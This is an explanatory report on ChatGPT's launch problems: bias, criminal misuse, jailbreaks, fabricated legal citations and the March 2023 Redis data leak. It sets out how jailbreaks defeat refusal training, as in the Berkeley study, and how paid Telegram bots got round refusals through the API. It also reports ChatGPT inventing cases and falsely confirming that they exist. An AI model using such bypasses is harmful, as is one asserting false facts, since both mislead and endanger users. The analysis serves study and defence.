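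ChatGPT sometimes refused these requests and explained that such a program would be discriminatory. When the reporter repeated the request, it wrote the code.

OpenAI had reason to expect biased answers, because it had found InstructGPT no less biased than GPT-3. In the launch post, it warned that ChatGPT would sometimes "exhibit biased behavior". Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Alba that such systems rely on statistical associations between words, which can be racist or sexist. People may also trust a biased program more than they would trust a person with the same prejudice. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor at Texas A&M University, told The Intercept that automating a decision can give it a "veneer of objectivity".

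OpenAI soon changed the answer about scientists, and ChatGPT began replying that race and gender were not appropriate criteria. Altman suggested that users give biased answers a thumbs down. Piantadosi told Alba he was disappointed that OpenAI was leaving the problem to its users, and called for a serious look at the system's design, training data and goals. The button was an easy way to collect examples, but he was right about its limits. Users can reject only answers they recognise as biased, and correcting an answer about scientists does not necessarily correct one about airline passengers.

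### Criminals try it out

Researchers at the cybersecurity company Check Point had shown that ChatGPT could write a convincing phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a file or giving up a password, and code for the later stages of an attack. They then looked for criminals doing the same. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), published on 6 January, describes three posts on underground forums:

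- **21 December 2022:** A user called USDoD shared a program that encrypted files, and said it was the first he had ever written. He confirmed that OpenAI's tool had helped him finish it. Check Point thought that someone could turn it into ransomware, which locks a victim's files, by fixing its errors.
- **29 December:** Another user shared a simple program for stealing documents from a computer. He was using ChatGPT to recreate malware from published descriptions.
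- **31 December:** A third user shared code for the payment system of an illegal marketplace. It looked up the current prices of cryptocurrencies.

USDoD already sold stolen databases and access to hacked companies, but he had little technical skill. Programming help could remove an obstacle for someone like him. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) made the same point on 10 January in *ChatGPT-Written Malware*, judging that the chatbot's code "isn't that good" but gave less skilled hackers new capabilities.

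Better refusal training would have prevented only some of this misuse. Looking up cryptocurrency prices is harmless, and Check Point acknowledged that people could also use the encryption code legitimately. A model given only the request cannot refuse such work without also refusing ordinary programmers.

There was little evidence of actual harm. Check Point called the tools "pretty basic", identified no victims and thought it too early to tell whether criminals would adopt ChatGPT widely. Axios' *Hackers are already abusing ChatGPT to write malware* (2023) repeated that caution. Check Point sells malware protection, so it has a reason to emphasise the threat. Recorded Future, another security company, took a similar view of who was most likely to misuse the chatbot. Its *I, Chatbot* (2023), dated 26 January, ranks cybercriminals as a more immediate threat than governments.

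By 7 February some criminals were using OpenAI's API instead of the chat page. Check Point (2023) found that ChatGPT now refused direct requests for malware or for a phishing email in a bank's name. But sellers on underground forums were advertising Telegram bots that passed requests to the API, which Check Point said had "very few if any anti-abuse measures". One seller gave customers 20 free queries and then charged $5.50 for every 100. According to an Ars Technica report cited by Rappler, the model being abused was text-davinci-003.

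Some buyers may just have wanted a bot inside Telegram. But if criminals were willing to pay to get round a free chatbot's refusals, those refusals were probably hindering them. The bots also complicate Agarwal's argument that GPT-3.5 was "already safe enough". Criminals could do without ChatGPT only because a GPT-3.5 model with weaker protection was also on sale, and OpenAI no longer required developers to register what they were building. Registration would have added a step, though criminals could have lied on the form.

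### Why the refusals failed

In *Jailbroken* (July 2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, offered a testable explanation of jailbreaks. They proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

**Competing objectives** arise because developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and refuse unsafe requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a jailbreak makes them conflict by tying a harmful request to instructions that look innocent. To refuse, the model would have to disobey those instructions, which its training has discouraged. Once it has begun to comply, it tends to carry on, because a sudden refusal would be an unlikely continuation of the text. Wei and colleagues put DAN in this category.

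**Mismatched generalization** arises because a model learns language from a huge range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples. It can therefore understand some harmful requests in forms that its refusal training never covered, and it answers them instead of refusing. The researchers' examples of this failure include unusual output formats, which may help explain why ChatGPT expressed prejudices in code that it would have declined to state in a sentence. OpenAI has not published enough about its training examples to confirm this.

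The researchers used both ideas to design new attacks and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They started with 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming. They also had GPT-4 write a larger set and kept 317 requests that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked directly. To avoid tailoring the attacks to this second set, they did not look at it until after collecting their results.

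The researchers' attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests they evaluated, including all 32 in the first set. An attack counted as successful if the model gave an answer on the forbidden subject, even an inaccurate one, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model gave criminals usable help. The researchers also checked that the attacks worked because of the conflict between instructions. When they reversed the instructions in one attack so that they no longer discouraged a refusal, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers.

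Wei and colleagues tested later models with more safety training than the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched, so the launch version was probably at least as easy to break. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. That is compatible with the Berkeley results, because a model can get much better at refusing such requests from ordinary users while a determined attacker still gets through.

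The researchers concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem, because a more capable model understands more kinds of request that its safety training may have missed. They argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. ChatGPT's moderation filter did not meet that standard, since it was much smaller than the chatbot and could miss misspelled text that the chatbot understood.

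### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI's staff told Heaven, for his March 2023 article, that they had known before the release that jailbreaks were possible and had seen the same kinds of unwanted answer from GPT-3.5. Agarwal said at one point that it was "quite easy" to write prompts that got past the refusals, but at another that users had to try "convoluted methods". Each description was true of some users, since some spent days inventing a prompt and others pasted it in.

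In the weeks after launch, staff went through the worst examples people had found and discussed how to fix each one. Some examples had gone viral on Twitter, and some users reported problems privately. OpenAI added the jailbreaks to the data it used for training and testing later models.

OpenAI also used adversarial training, in which one chatbot writes prompts meant to make another break its rules. OpenAI added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data in the hope that the model would learn to ignore them. The method can produce attacks much faster than people can, and it fills some of the gaps that Wei and colleagues described as mismatched generalization. It helps less with competing objectives, because the finished model still has to follow instructions and refuse some of them.

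Leike was optimistic that adversarial training would make jailbreaking much harder, but he was not sure the problem would ever go away entirely. He also defended monitoring how people used the system and responding, arguing that nobody could foresee everything that would happen after release.

### What OpenAI failed to foresee

OpenAI foresaw that jailbreaks were possible, but seems to have been much less prepared for how many people would look for them. Suppose one user in 10,000 has the skill and patience to find a new jailbreak. There is only a 0.4% chance that any of 40 beta testers will find one, but about 100 of a million users will. Once one of them posts it, everyone else can use it without any skill, so the difficulty of finding a jailbreak provides very little protection.

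The unexpected size of the audience does not fully excuse OpenAI. At the same rate, the 100,000 users that staff gave as their highest guess would have included ten people able to find a jailbreak, and a single Reddit post would have been enough to spread it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Meta's Galactica had also made headlines for offensive or otherwise problematic answers, and the companies had withdrawn them. OpenAI could have predicted that people would try to get embarrassing answers from ChatGPT, even if it could not have predicted that this would become a hobby. By April 2023 the hobbyists included anonymous Reddit users, technology workers and university professors, Fortune (2023) reported, and a website called Jailbreak Chat collected their prompts.

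At launch, OpenAI had asked for examples of harmful answers that nobody had tried to provoke, but DAN's users provoked them deliberately. The Intercept's questions about air travellers were closer to what OpenAI had asked for, because they exposed a fault without a jailbreak.

Schulman admitted that he had underestimated public interest in ChatGPT's politics, and thought OpenAI might have made better decisions when it collected the training data. Piantadosi was criticising the company for doing too little about prejudice, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was tweeting that AI safety and AI ethics amounted to censorship. In February 2023 OpenAI acknowledged that users had shared answers they considered politically biased or offensive, and said many of their concerns were valid.

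People looking for evidence of bias in ChatGPT could usually find some. After GPT-4 came out, researchers at the Brookings think tank gave ChatGPT pairs of related political statements and found that its answers sometimes implied support for opposite positions, with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A screenshot of one answer could therefore suggest a firm opinion that the model would contradict in its next answer.

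OpenAI's misjudgement about politics is the hardest of its misjudgements to excuse. A jailbreak takes some ingenuity, but OpenAI could predict that millions of people would ask a new chatbot about politicians, race and religion. It had written rules for its raters on controversial topics months before the launch, so it knew these questions would come.

### Jailbreaks in 2026

Jailbreaking has become much harder on the best-protected models but remains easy on others. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models by trying to break their safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

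The effort required to break safeguards had risen sharply in some cases. The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model with a publicly known method, and more than seven hours to develop a new method for the later one. Safeguards were usually weaker on other subjects. More capable models were not reliably safer, and differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute found that protection depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into it.

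Later tests show how wide the differences have become. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with the group's automated tools. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
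|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all areas, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

FAR.AI cautioned that its result did not guarantee safety, because it had tried only a selection of attacks and a skilled attacker would do better. Earlier in 2026, experts at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Some developers are also slow to fix known problems. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

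OpenAI's own figures also show partial progress. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its new model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported in its safety overview for Astra that the model also refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessor. The company also runs separate classifiers around the model and looks for abuse afterwards, which may be why GPT-5.6 Sol did well in FAR.AI's tests despite its lower refusal rate. OpenAI still retests new models on jailbreaks it found earlier, as it began doing with ChatGPT.

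The extra layers matter because training can still go wrong. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests in one biology test when OpenAI had switched off the separate classifiers. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. Versions with all safeguards running had refused throughout.

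## Fabricated answers in public use

ChatGPT could give false answers even to users who weren't trying to jailbreak it. Fabrication had been the team's biggest worry before the launch, and OpenAI listed it first among ChatGPT's limitations in the launch post.

### Why OpenAI had no easy fix

OpenAI wrote in the post that fixing the problem was "challenging", and gave three reasons.

One problem was that training had no source of truth. The reward model predicted what raters would like, and that step included no fact-checking. Suppose a user asks when a small railway opened. One answer gives the correct year, 1874. Another gives 12 May 1881 and an engineer's name, both invented. A rater who doesn't check may prefer the second answer because it is more detailed, and the model then learns to supply details. Raters could reward truthfulness only when they knew the answer or looked it up.

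OpenAI also wrote that a more cautious model declines questions it could have answered correctly. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Its developers then retrain it to decline when unsure, and it declines 40 of the same questions, including 25 it had got wrong and 15 it had got right. Its false answers fall from 30 to 5, but users lose 15 correct ones.

The remaining reason was that trainers wrote example answers for the model to imitate but could not see what the model had learned, which determines the ideal answer. Suppose a trainer from a small town in Malta writes down the name of its mayor. If the model never learned that name, the example teaches it only to answer questions about mayors with a confident name, when the best answer would have been "I don't know". The opposite can also happen, when a trainer admits to not knowing something that the model has learned.

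### Stack Overflow's ban and Altman's warning

The moderators of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, had temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT by 5 December 2022, five days after the launch. In a statement quoted in Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT*, they said the answers were often wrong, "typically look like they might be good" and were very easy to produce. Users had posted thousands of them, and checking one often required a careful reading by someone who knew the subject, according to Spiria's *ChatGPT temporarily banned on Stack Overflow* (2022). ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* reported that the moderators called the answers "substantially harmful" to the site.

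The ease of producing the answers mattered as much as their inaccuracy. If an expert needs five minutes to check each answer, checking 3,000 answers takes 250 hours, while the people posting them may have spent a minute on each.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI founder warns against ChatGPT use for important things*, Altman also warned on Twitter that month that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited" but good enough at some things to create "a misleading impression of greatness". He thought it was great for creative inspiration, but considered it a mistake to use it for important tasks.

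### The invented cases in Mata v. Avianca

Less than three months later, Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for legal research. His client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit Mata's knee during a flight. Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, so Schwartz wanted earlier decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had extended the deadline.

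Schwartz normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from press reports and his family, and testified that he "falsely assumed" it was "like a super search engine". In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), P. Kevin Castel, the federal judge in the case, wrote that ChatGPT first answered in general terms without citing cases, then made some up when Schwartz typed requests such as "show me more cases". Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the decisions it cited.

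One of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was attributed to real judges and cited other cases that did not exist. It began as a claim over one man's death and turned into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Another invented decision cited itself as precedent.

Avianca's lawyers reported on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases. The court also searched for them, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He submitted excerpts written by ChatGPT and compiled by Schwartz. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the main legal databases.

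On 22 June, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and their firm in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023). He also ordered them to write to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as an author and enclose the fake opinion.

Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith by standing by the cases and misleading the court. He wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had been honest earlier. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it, so a stronger warning from OpenAI might not have stopped him.

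But his first mistake was thinking that ChatGPT was a search engine. A search engine can lead people to a page that contains errors, but it does not normally invent the page. A researcher quoted in VentureBeat's *The hidden danger of ChatGPT and generative AI* had called language models "not fit" for search, partly because they make things up. Someone who takes ChatGPT for a search engine may read a warning about incorrect information and still assume that the cases ChatGPT cites exist.

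### Walters v. OpenAI

Fabrications could also damage the reputation of people who had never used ChatGPT. On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-rights website, asked the chatbot about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the company's account of the exchange. When Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarised it accurately. He then started a new conversation and provided only a link. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but when he sent the link again, it described an embezzlement case that did not exist and later named Mark Walters, a radio host, as the defendant.

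In both Riehl's and Schwartz's conversations, ChatGPT's first answer contained no fabricated case, but it invented one when the user persisted. It also failed to catch its own error. When Riehl challenged its summary, ChatGPT replied that the document appeared to be a "genuine legal complaint" against Walters.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in June 2023. It was apparently the first lawsuit over defamatory output from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason, of the Superior Court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI on every main point:

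- **The statement was not defamatory.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. He had seen OpenAI's disclaimers, knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's training data ended.
- **Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.** He had no evidence that it was less careful than a reasonable publisher. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
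- **There were no damages to recover.** Walters admitted that the false statement had not harmed him.

Walters had argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would fabricate information. Cason rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for every mistake, no matter how hard the developer had tried to prevent it.

The law professor Eric Goldman thought the claim was so weak that the ruling settled little. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman), he wrote that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, there is no point in bringing them. He added that OpenAI is so large that it helps set the industry standard by which courts would judge it.

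Riehl was also unusually well placed to spot the error, because he sat on the foundation's board, was a friend of Walters and had the real complaint. The ABA Journal reported that he established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and never published it. An employer looking up a job applicant would have had none of these advantages.

### What OpenAI told users

At launch, ChatGPT's opening page listed examples, capabilities and limitations. The limitations included a warning that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information", which an early review, *The ChatGPT chatbot from OpenAI is amazing, creative, and totally wrong*, noted. OpenAI later told the Georgia court that users also saw a warning when they signed up or logged in. The company added more warnings over the next few months.

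| Where | When | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post | 30 November 2022 | Answers sometimes sound plausible but are wrong |
| Opening page | At launch | Information may "occasionally" be incorrect |
| Altman's tweets | December 2022 | It is a mistake to use ChatGPT for important tasks |
| Terms of use | 14 March 2023 | Users should check accuracy, including by human review |
| Below the text box | By May 2023 | Information about "people, places, or facts" may be inaccurate |

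Altman's warning was the most useful because it told people what not to do with the product, but users who did not follow news about ChatGPT could easily miss it. They were much more likely to see the opening page, where the wording was milder. The Verge's *OpenAI isn’t doing enough to make ChatGPT’s limitations clear* pointed out that this wording would suit almost any source of information and was one of nine points on the page. The article also blamed users for ignoring the warnings.

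OpenAI relied on disclosure. Leike told Heaven that the company had to be "very up-front, and manage expectations". Disclosure could work well with developers, who can check a model's answers before customers see them, but members of the public often ask a question because they don't know the answer. If one answer in 20 is false and nothing distinguishes it from the others, a careful user has to check all 20.

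Warnings also reach only the person using the chatbot. People who read a ChatGPT answer on Stack Overflow may not have known where it came from. Mata relied on his lawyers, and the judges named in the fake opinions had no part in the conversation.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for releasing ChatGPT with warnings. Nobody knew how to eliminate fabrication, wrong answers did little harm in many uses, and the company acknowledged the problem from the first day. Riehl's scepticism also shows that experienced users could learn to check what they read.

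But OpenAI could have done more even without solving the underlying problem. Legal citations follow a standard format that software can recognise, so ChatGPT could have displayed a specific warning whenever it produced one. OpenAI was already running a separate filter on the chatbot's text, which suggests such a check was feasible. By relying on disclosure instead, OpenAI left most of the work of managing the fault to users, many of whom were poorly equipped for it.

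Widespread publicity about the Mata case did not work as a warning. When the story broke, Willison expected it to make many lawyers and other professionals more careful, but two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), he called that assumption naive.

### Why newer models still guess

OpenAI returned to the causes of fabrication in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The paper argued that the problem starts in a model's main training and persists because the usual tests reward guessing.

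They compared writing a true statement with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. If a model cannot reliably tell true statements from false ones, it will also write false ones. They proved this relationship for a base model, meaning one that has not yet had further training such as RLHF:

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's statements that are wrong.
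- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often the model misjudges statements when half are valid and half are errors. The letters stand for "is it valid".
- $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements.
- $\delta$ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. It is usually small after the main training.

Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern that a model could learn. Ignoring leap years, each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of correct to wrong answers, $|V|/|E|$, is about 0.003. If a model misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays and $\delta$ is 0.01, at least about 19% of the birthday statements it writes will be wrong.

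The result holds even if the training text contains no errors. It also implies a minimum error rate for facts of this kind. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Further training could teach the model to admit that it does not know, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and gets nothing by declining to answer. If a wrong answer lost half a point, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05 points, so declining would score better. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the main tests so that wrong answers score lower than "I don't know", because adding a few separate tests for fabrication would leave the incentive to guess in place.

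Their argument makes OpenAI's earlier point about caution more serious. In the example of 100 questions, the cautious model makes 25 fewer errors, but its score on an ordinary test falls from 70 to 55. A company that wants to top the rankings therefore has a reason to release the model that guesses. The argument does not show that fabrication is inevitable, since a model can always decline to answer. OpenAI can also train its own models differently without waiting for its rivals to change their tests.

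In May 2025, Kalai asked three popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. None of them searched the web, and all three gave a wrong title.

### Error rates and court filings in 2026

No single figure describes how often chatbots fabricate, because the rate depends on the questions and on whether the model can look things up. On some plans, ChatGPT can now search the web and cite what it finds, according to OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth*, which also warns that the model may sound confident when it is wrong. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) shows that OpenAI tests new models on cases that users have flagged. Progress may not be steady, however. Developers who tried GPT-6.2 in November complained that it fabricated more, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园.

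Retrieving real documents before answering reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it. Specialist legal research tools that do this still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those figures come from older tools and are weak evidence about ordinary conversations with ChatGPT.

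Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It covers all AI tools, not just ChatGPT, and includes a few cases in which AI use was only alleged. The database had 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

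The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had found 117 for the fourth quarter when Robert's article appeared, a little over halfway through that quarter, though he may still add some. He credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and told Robert that he did not think there were "that many cases, all things considered".

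He has a point, given how many documents courts receive. But the database includes only fabrications that a court noticed and wrote about, so the true number is higher. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They often use AI because they cannot get a lawyer, so they have no lawyer to check its citations.

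## The data exposure of 20 March 2023

On Monday 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users found the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat histories. Users' reports brought the problem to light, according to *OpenAI*, an article by Paganini (2023) on the website Security Affairs. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline that day. Later in the week it announced that the same fault might have exposed some subscribers' payment details. The fault was in the software that ran the website, not in the language model, so neither refusal training nor the moderation filter could have prevented it.

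### How ChatGPT fetched user data

A website like ChatGPT keeps its permanent records in a database. Because database lookups take time, busy sites keep copies of frequently used data in a cache, a temporary store that is faster to read. According to its post-mortem, OpenAI cached user information in Redis, a popular open-source program, so that its server did not have to check the database for every request. It spread the work over several copies of Redis.

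The server communicated with Redis through redis-py, a library of ready-made code. Opening a new connection for every request would be slow, so redis-py kept a pool of open ones. The server took a connection from the pool, sent a request, read the reply and put the connection back. The next request sent over that connection might be for a different user.

The server also used asyncio, a Python library that lets a program work on other tasks while it waits for a reply. The program can cancel a task it no longer needs, for instance because the user has closed the page.

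Redis answers the requests on a connection in the order they arrive, and an ordinary reply has no label to show which request it answers. redis-py therefore treats the next reply as the answer to the request it has just sent. This works only if it has read every earlier reply.

### How user B received user A's data

The fault occurred when the server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply. redis-py put the connection back in the pool even though a reply was still on its way. Here is what could happen next:

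| Step | Event | Unread replies on the connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The server requests A's chat titles | None |
| 2 | The server cancels the request, and the connection goes back to the pool | None |
| 3 | Redis sends A's titles | A's titles |
| 4 | The server uses the same connection to request B's titles, and Redis sends them | A's titles, then B's |
| 5 | The server reads the first reply and shows A's titles to B | B's titles |
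| 6 | The server requests C's titles on the same connection, and shows B's titles to C | C's titles |

The connection stays one reply behind. The pseudonymous programmer drago-balto showed this in *Off by 1* (2023), a bug report sent to the library's developers on 17 March, three days before the exposure. The test program stored "foo" in one record and "bar" in another, then cancelled a request for the first. When it asked for the second record, it received "foo". It then sent a "ping", a test message that Redis answers with "PONG", and got the wrong reply. When it asked for the first record again, it received "PONG".

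Most of these mix-ups did not reveal anything. OpenAI wrote that they usually caused a server error, and the user had to try again. The error occurred because the leftover data was the wrong type for the request. *Fix handling of CancelledError by async client*, an earlier proposal to repair the library, gives the example of a request to check whether a record exists. The reply should be a number, but the program receives the leftover word "PONG" and stops with an error. But one user's list of chat titles has the same type as another's, so the server accepted it as valid.

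### The change at 1 a.m.

The fault occurs only when a request is cancelled in the brief gap between sending it and reading the response, so it should normally be rare. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI changed its server and unintentionally caused a spike in cancelled requests. OpenAI did not describe the change in its post-mortem or say how many requests the server cancelled.

A hypothetical example shows why the spike mattered. Suppose the server sends Redis 50 million requests a day and one in ten million returns another user's data. About five people a day would see someone else's data, and OpenAI could easily mistake their reports for some other problem. If a change made the fault 100 times as common, about 190 people would be shown another user's data in nine hours.

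Soon after the change, at 2:18 a.m., OpenAI began investigating an outage. It deployed a fix at 2:42 and declared the incident resolved at 3:17 (OpenAI, 2023), but subscribers' payment details remained at risk until 10 a.m. OpenAI has not said whether the outage and the data exposure had the same cause.

A much larger outage began at 8 a.m., according to Digital Trends (2023). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023) shows that the company started investigating at 9:41 and had identified the cause by 11:58. It restored service for everyone by 7:54 p.m. Chat histories returned later, except for a few hours of conversations that OpenAI could not recover.

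### What other users could see

The exposed data depended on which page or email another person opened:

| Data | Who might have seen it |
|---|---|
| Chat titles | Another user who was active at the time |
| Possibly the first message of a new conversation | Another user who was active around the same time |
| Card type and last four digits of the card number | Someone who received another subscriber's confirmation email |
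| Name, email address, payment address, card type, last four digits and expiry date | A subscriber who opened the "Manage my subscription" page |

OpenAI said full card numbers were never exposed. The payment details in the last two rows belonged to subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, and were mainly at risk between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. OpenAI thought both kinds of payment exposure might also have happened before 20 March, but had not confirmed any cases.

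The payment details would be the most useful to a fraudster, who could quote the last digits of a card to make a fake email convincing. Chat titles may have been more personal, because a title that summarises a conversation can reveal an illness or a legal problem, although a stranger would not necessarily know whose chat it was.

OpenAI wrote that the bug "may have caused the unintentional visibility" of payment details for 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active during a particular nine-hour window. People often misread this figure, which is not a share of all ChatGPT users or even of all Plus subscribers, and which may include people whose details nobody saw. OpenAI believed the number whose data another person had actually seen was "extremely low", because someone had to open a misdirected email or the subscription page at the wrong time.

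OpenAI did not publish the number of active subscribers, so readers could not convert the percentage into a number of people. If there were 100,000, the bug may have exposed the payment details of 1,200. A reader commenting on flyingpenguin's security blog post *Privacy Violations Shutdown OpenAI ChatGPT and Beg Investigation* argued that companies should have to report "real numbers of real users". The complaint is fair because OpenAI had identified the affected subscribers in order to notify them. OpenAI also gave no figure for the users whose chat titles had appeared in other people's histories.

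### Repairs to ChatGPT and to the library

OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch as soon as it identified the bug. It also added a check to its own system to confirm that data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. In the example above, the server would detect that the titles belonged to A and not show them to B. B might get an error, but the check would prevent the leak even if redis-py still had the bug.

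OpenAI searched its logs to make sure messages were available only to the right users, and improved its logging so it could tell if the problem returned. It also enlarged and strengthened its Redis cluster to make connection errors less likely under "extreme load".

The library's developers needed more than one attempt to fix the fault. Version 4.5.3 protected only pipelined commands, which a program sends in a batch. In *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open*, drago-balto reproduced the fault in that version with single commands, then found that version 4.5.4 had fixed it. *CVE-2023-28859 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes the second repair as addressing asynchronous connections in general. OpenAI had written that the bug appeared only in the asynchronous client for Redis Cluster, the version of Redis that runs across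 several machines, but drago-balto had demonstrated it with the ordinary client.

The first vulnerability record, reproduced by Rapid7 (2023), rated the flaw's severity at only 3.7 out of 10. That score describes a flaw that is hard for an attacker to exploit and would reveal limited information. It does not account for how many people are affected when a very popular website triggers the flaw by accident.

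### A known kind of bug

Redis-py used to protect against this problem by closing a connection whenever something interrupted a command, so that nobody could reuse it. But this got in the way of programmers who wanted to stop waiting after a set time and keep using the same connection, as a contributor explained in *Connection class disconnects on BaseException*. The contributor then removed the protection for such interruptions. The change, which kristjanvalur described in *Catch Exception and not BaseException in the Connection*, appeared in a test release of version 4.4.0.

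In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, tobymao (2022) reported in *Connection task cancel doesn't clean up and hangs* that version 4.4.0 no longer disconnected when a program cancelled a task. In *BaseException at I/O corrupts Connection*, a discussion of the same kind of fault, one participant noted that the developers had reintroduced it twice. kristjanvalur replied that better tests would probably have caught the latest regression. The developers later reversed the change.

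OpenAI did not say which version of redis-py it was using, so it is unclear whether this change caused ChatGPT's problem. But drago-balto confirmed that the bug reported on 17 March was the one that affected ChatGPT.

Other companies had also encountered the fault. In the same discussion, an engineer who had worked on Lyft's bikes and scooters recalled that it took perhaps a day for one of their servers to develop a bad connection. Colleagues often shut down the affected server and moved on. The engineer eventually investigated, went back to an older version of the library and added a test to stop anyone upgrading it without noticing the problem. Careful users of redis-py could therefore find and avoid the fault, though an experienced team could miss it for some time.

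### Earlier sightings and the bug bounty

After OpenAI published its explanation, several people on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, said they had seen the problem earlier. One claimed to have reproduced it two or three times in January by starting a conversation and refreshing the page before ChatGPT answered, but had not told OpenAI because it offered no reward. Another had used ChatGPT's feedback system to report seeing other people's conversation titles about seven or eight weeks before, and a third had posted about the bug on OpenAI's forum on 16 March, but neither had received a reply.

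These accounts are hard to check, and some of the sightings may have had another cause. One commenter remembered an earlier explanation that, when overloaded, the system sometimes received no conversation to summarise and invented a title. But refreshing a page could plausibly cancel a request at the wrong moment, which fits the January account. If any of the reports was right, OpenAI missed a chance to investigate before the change on 20 March made the fault much more common.

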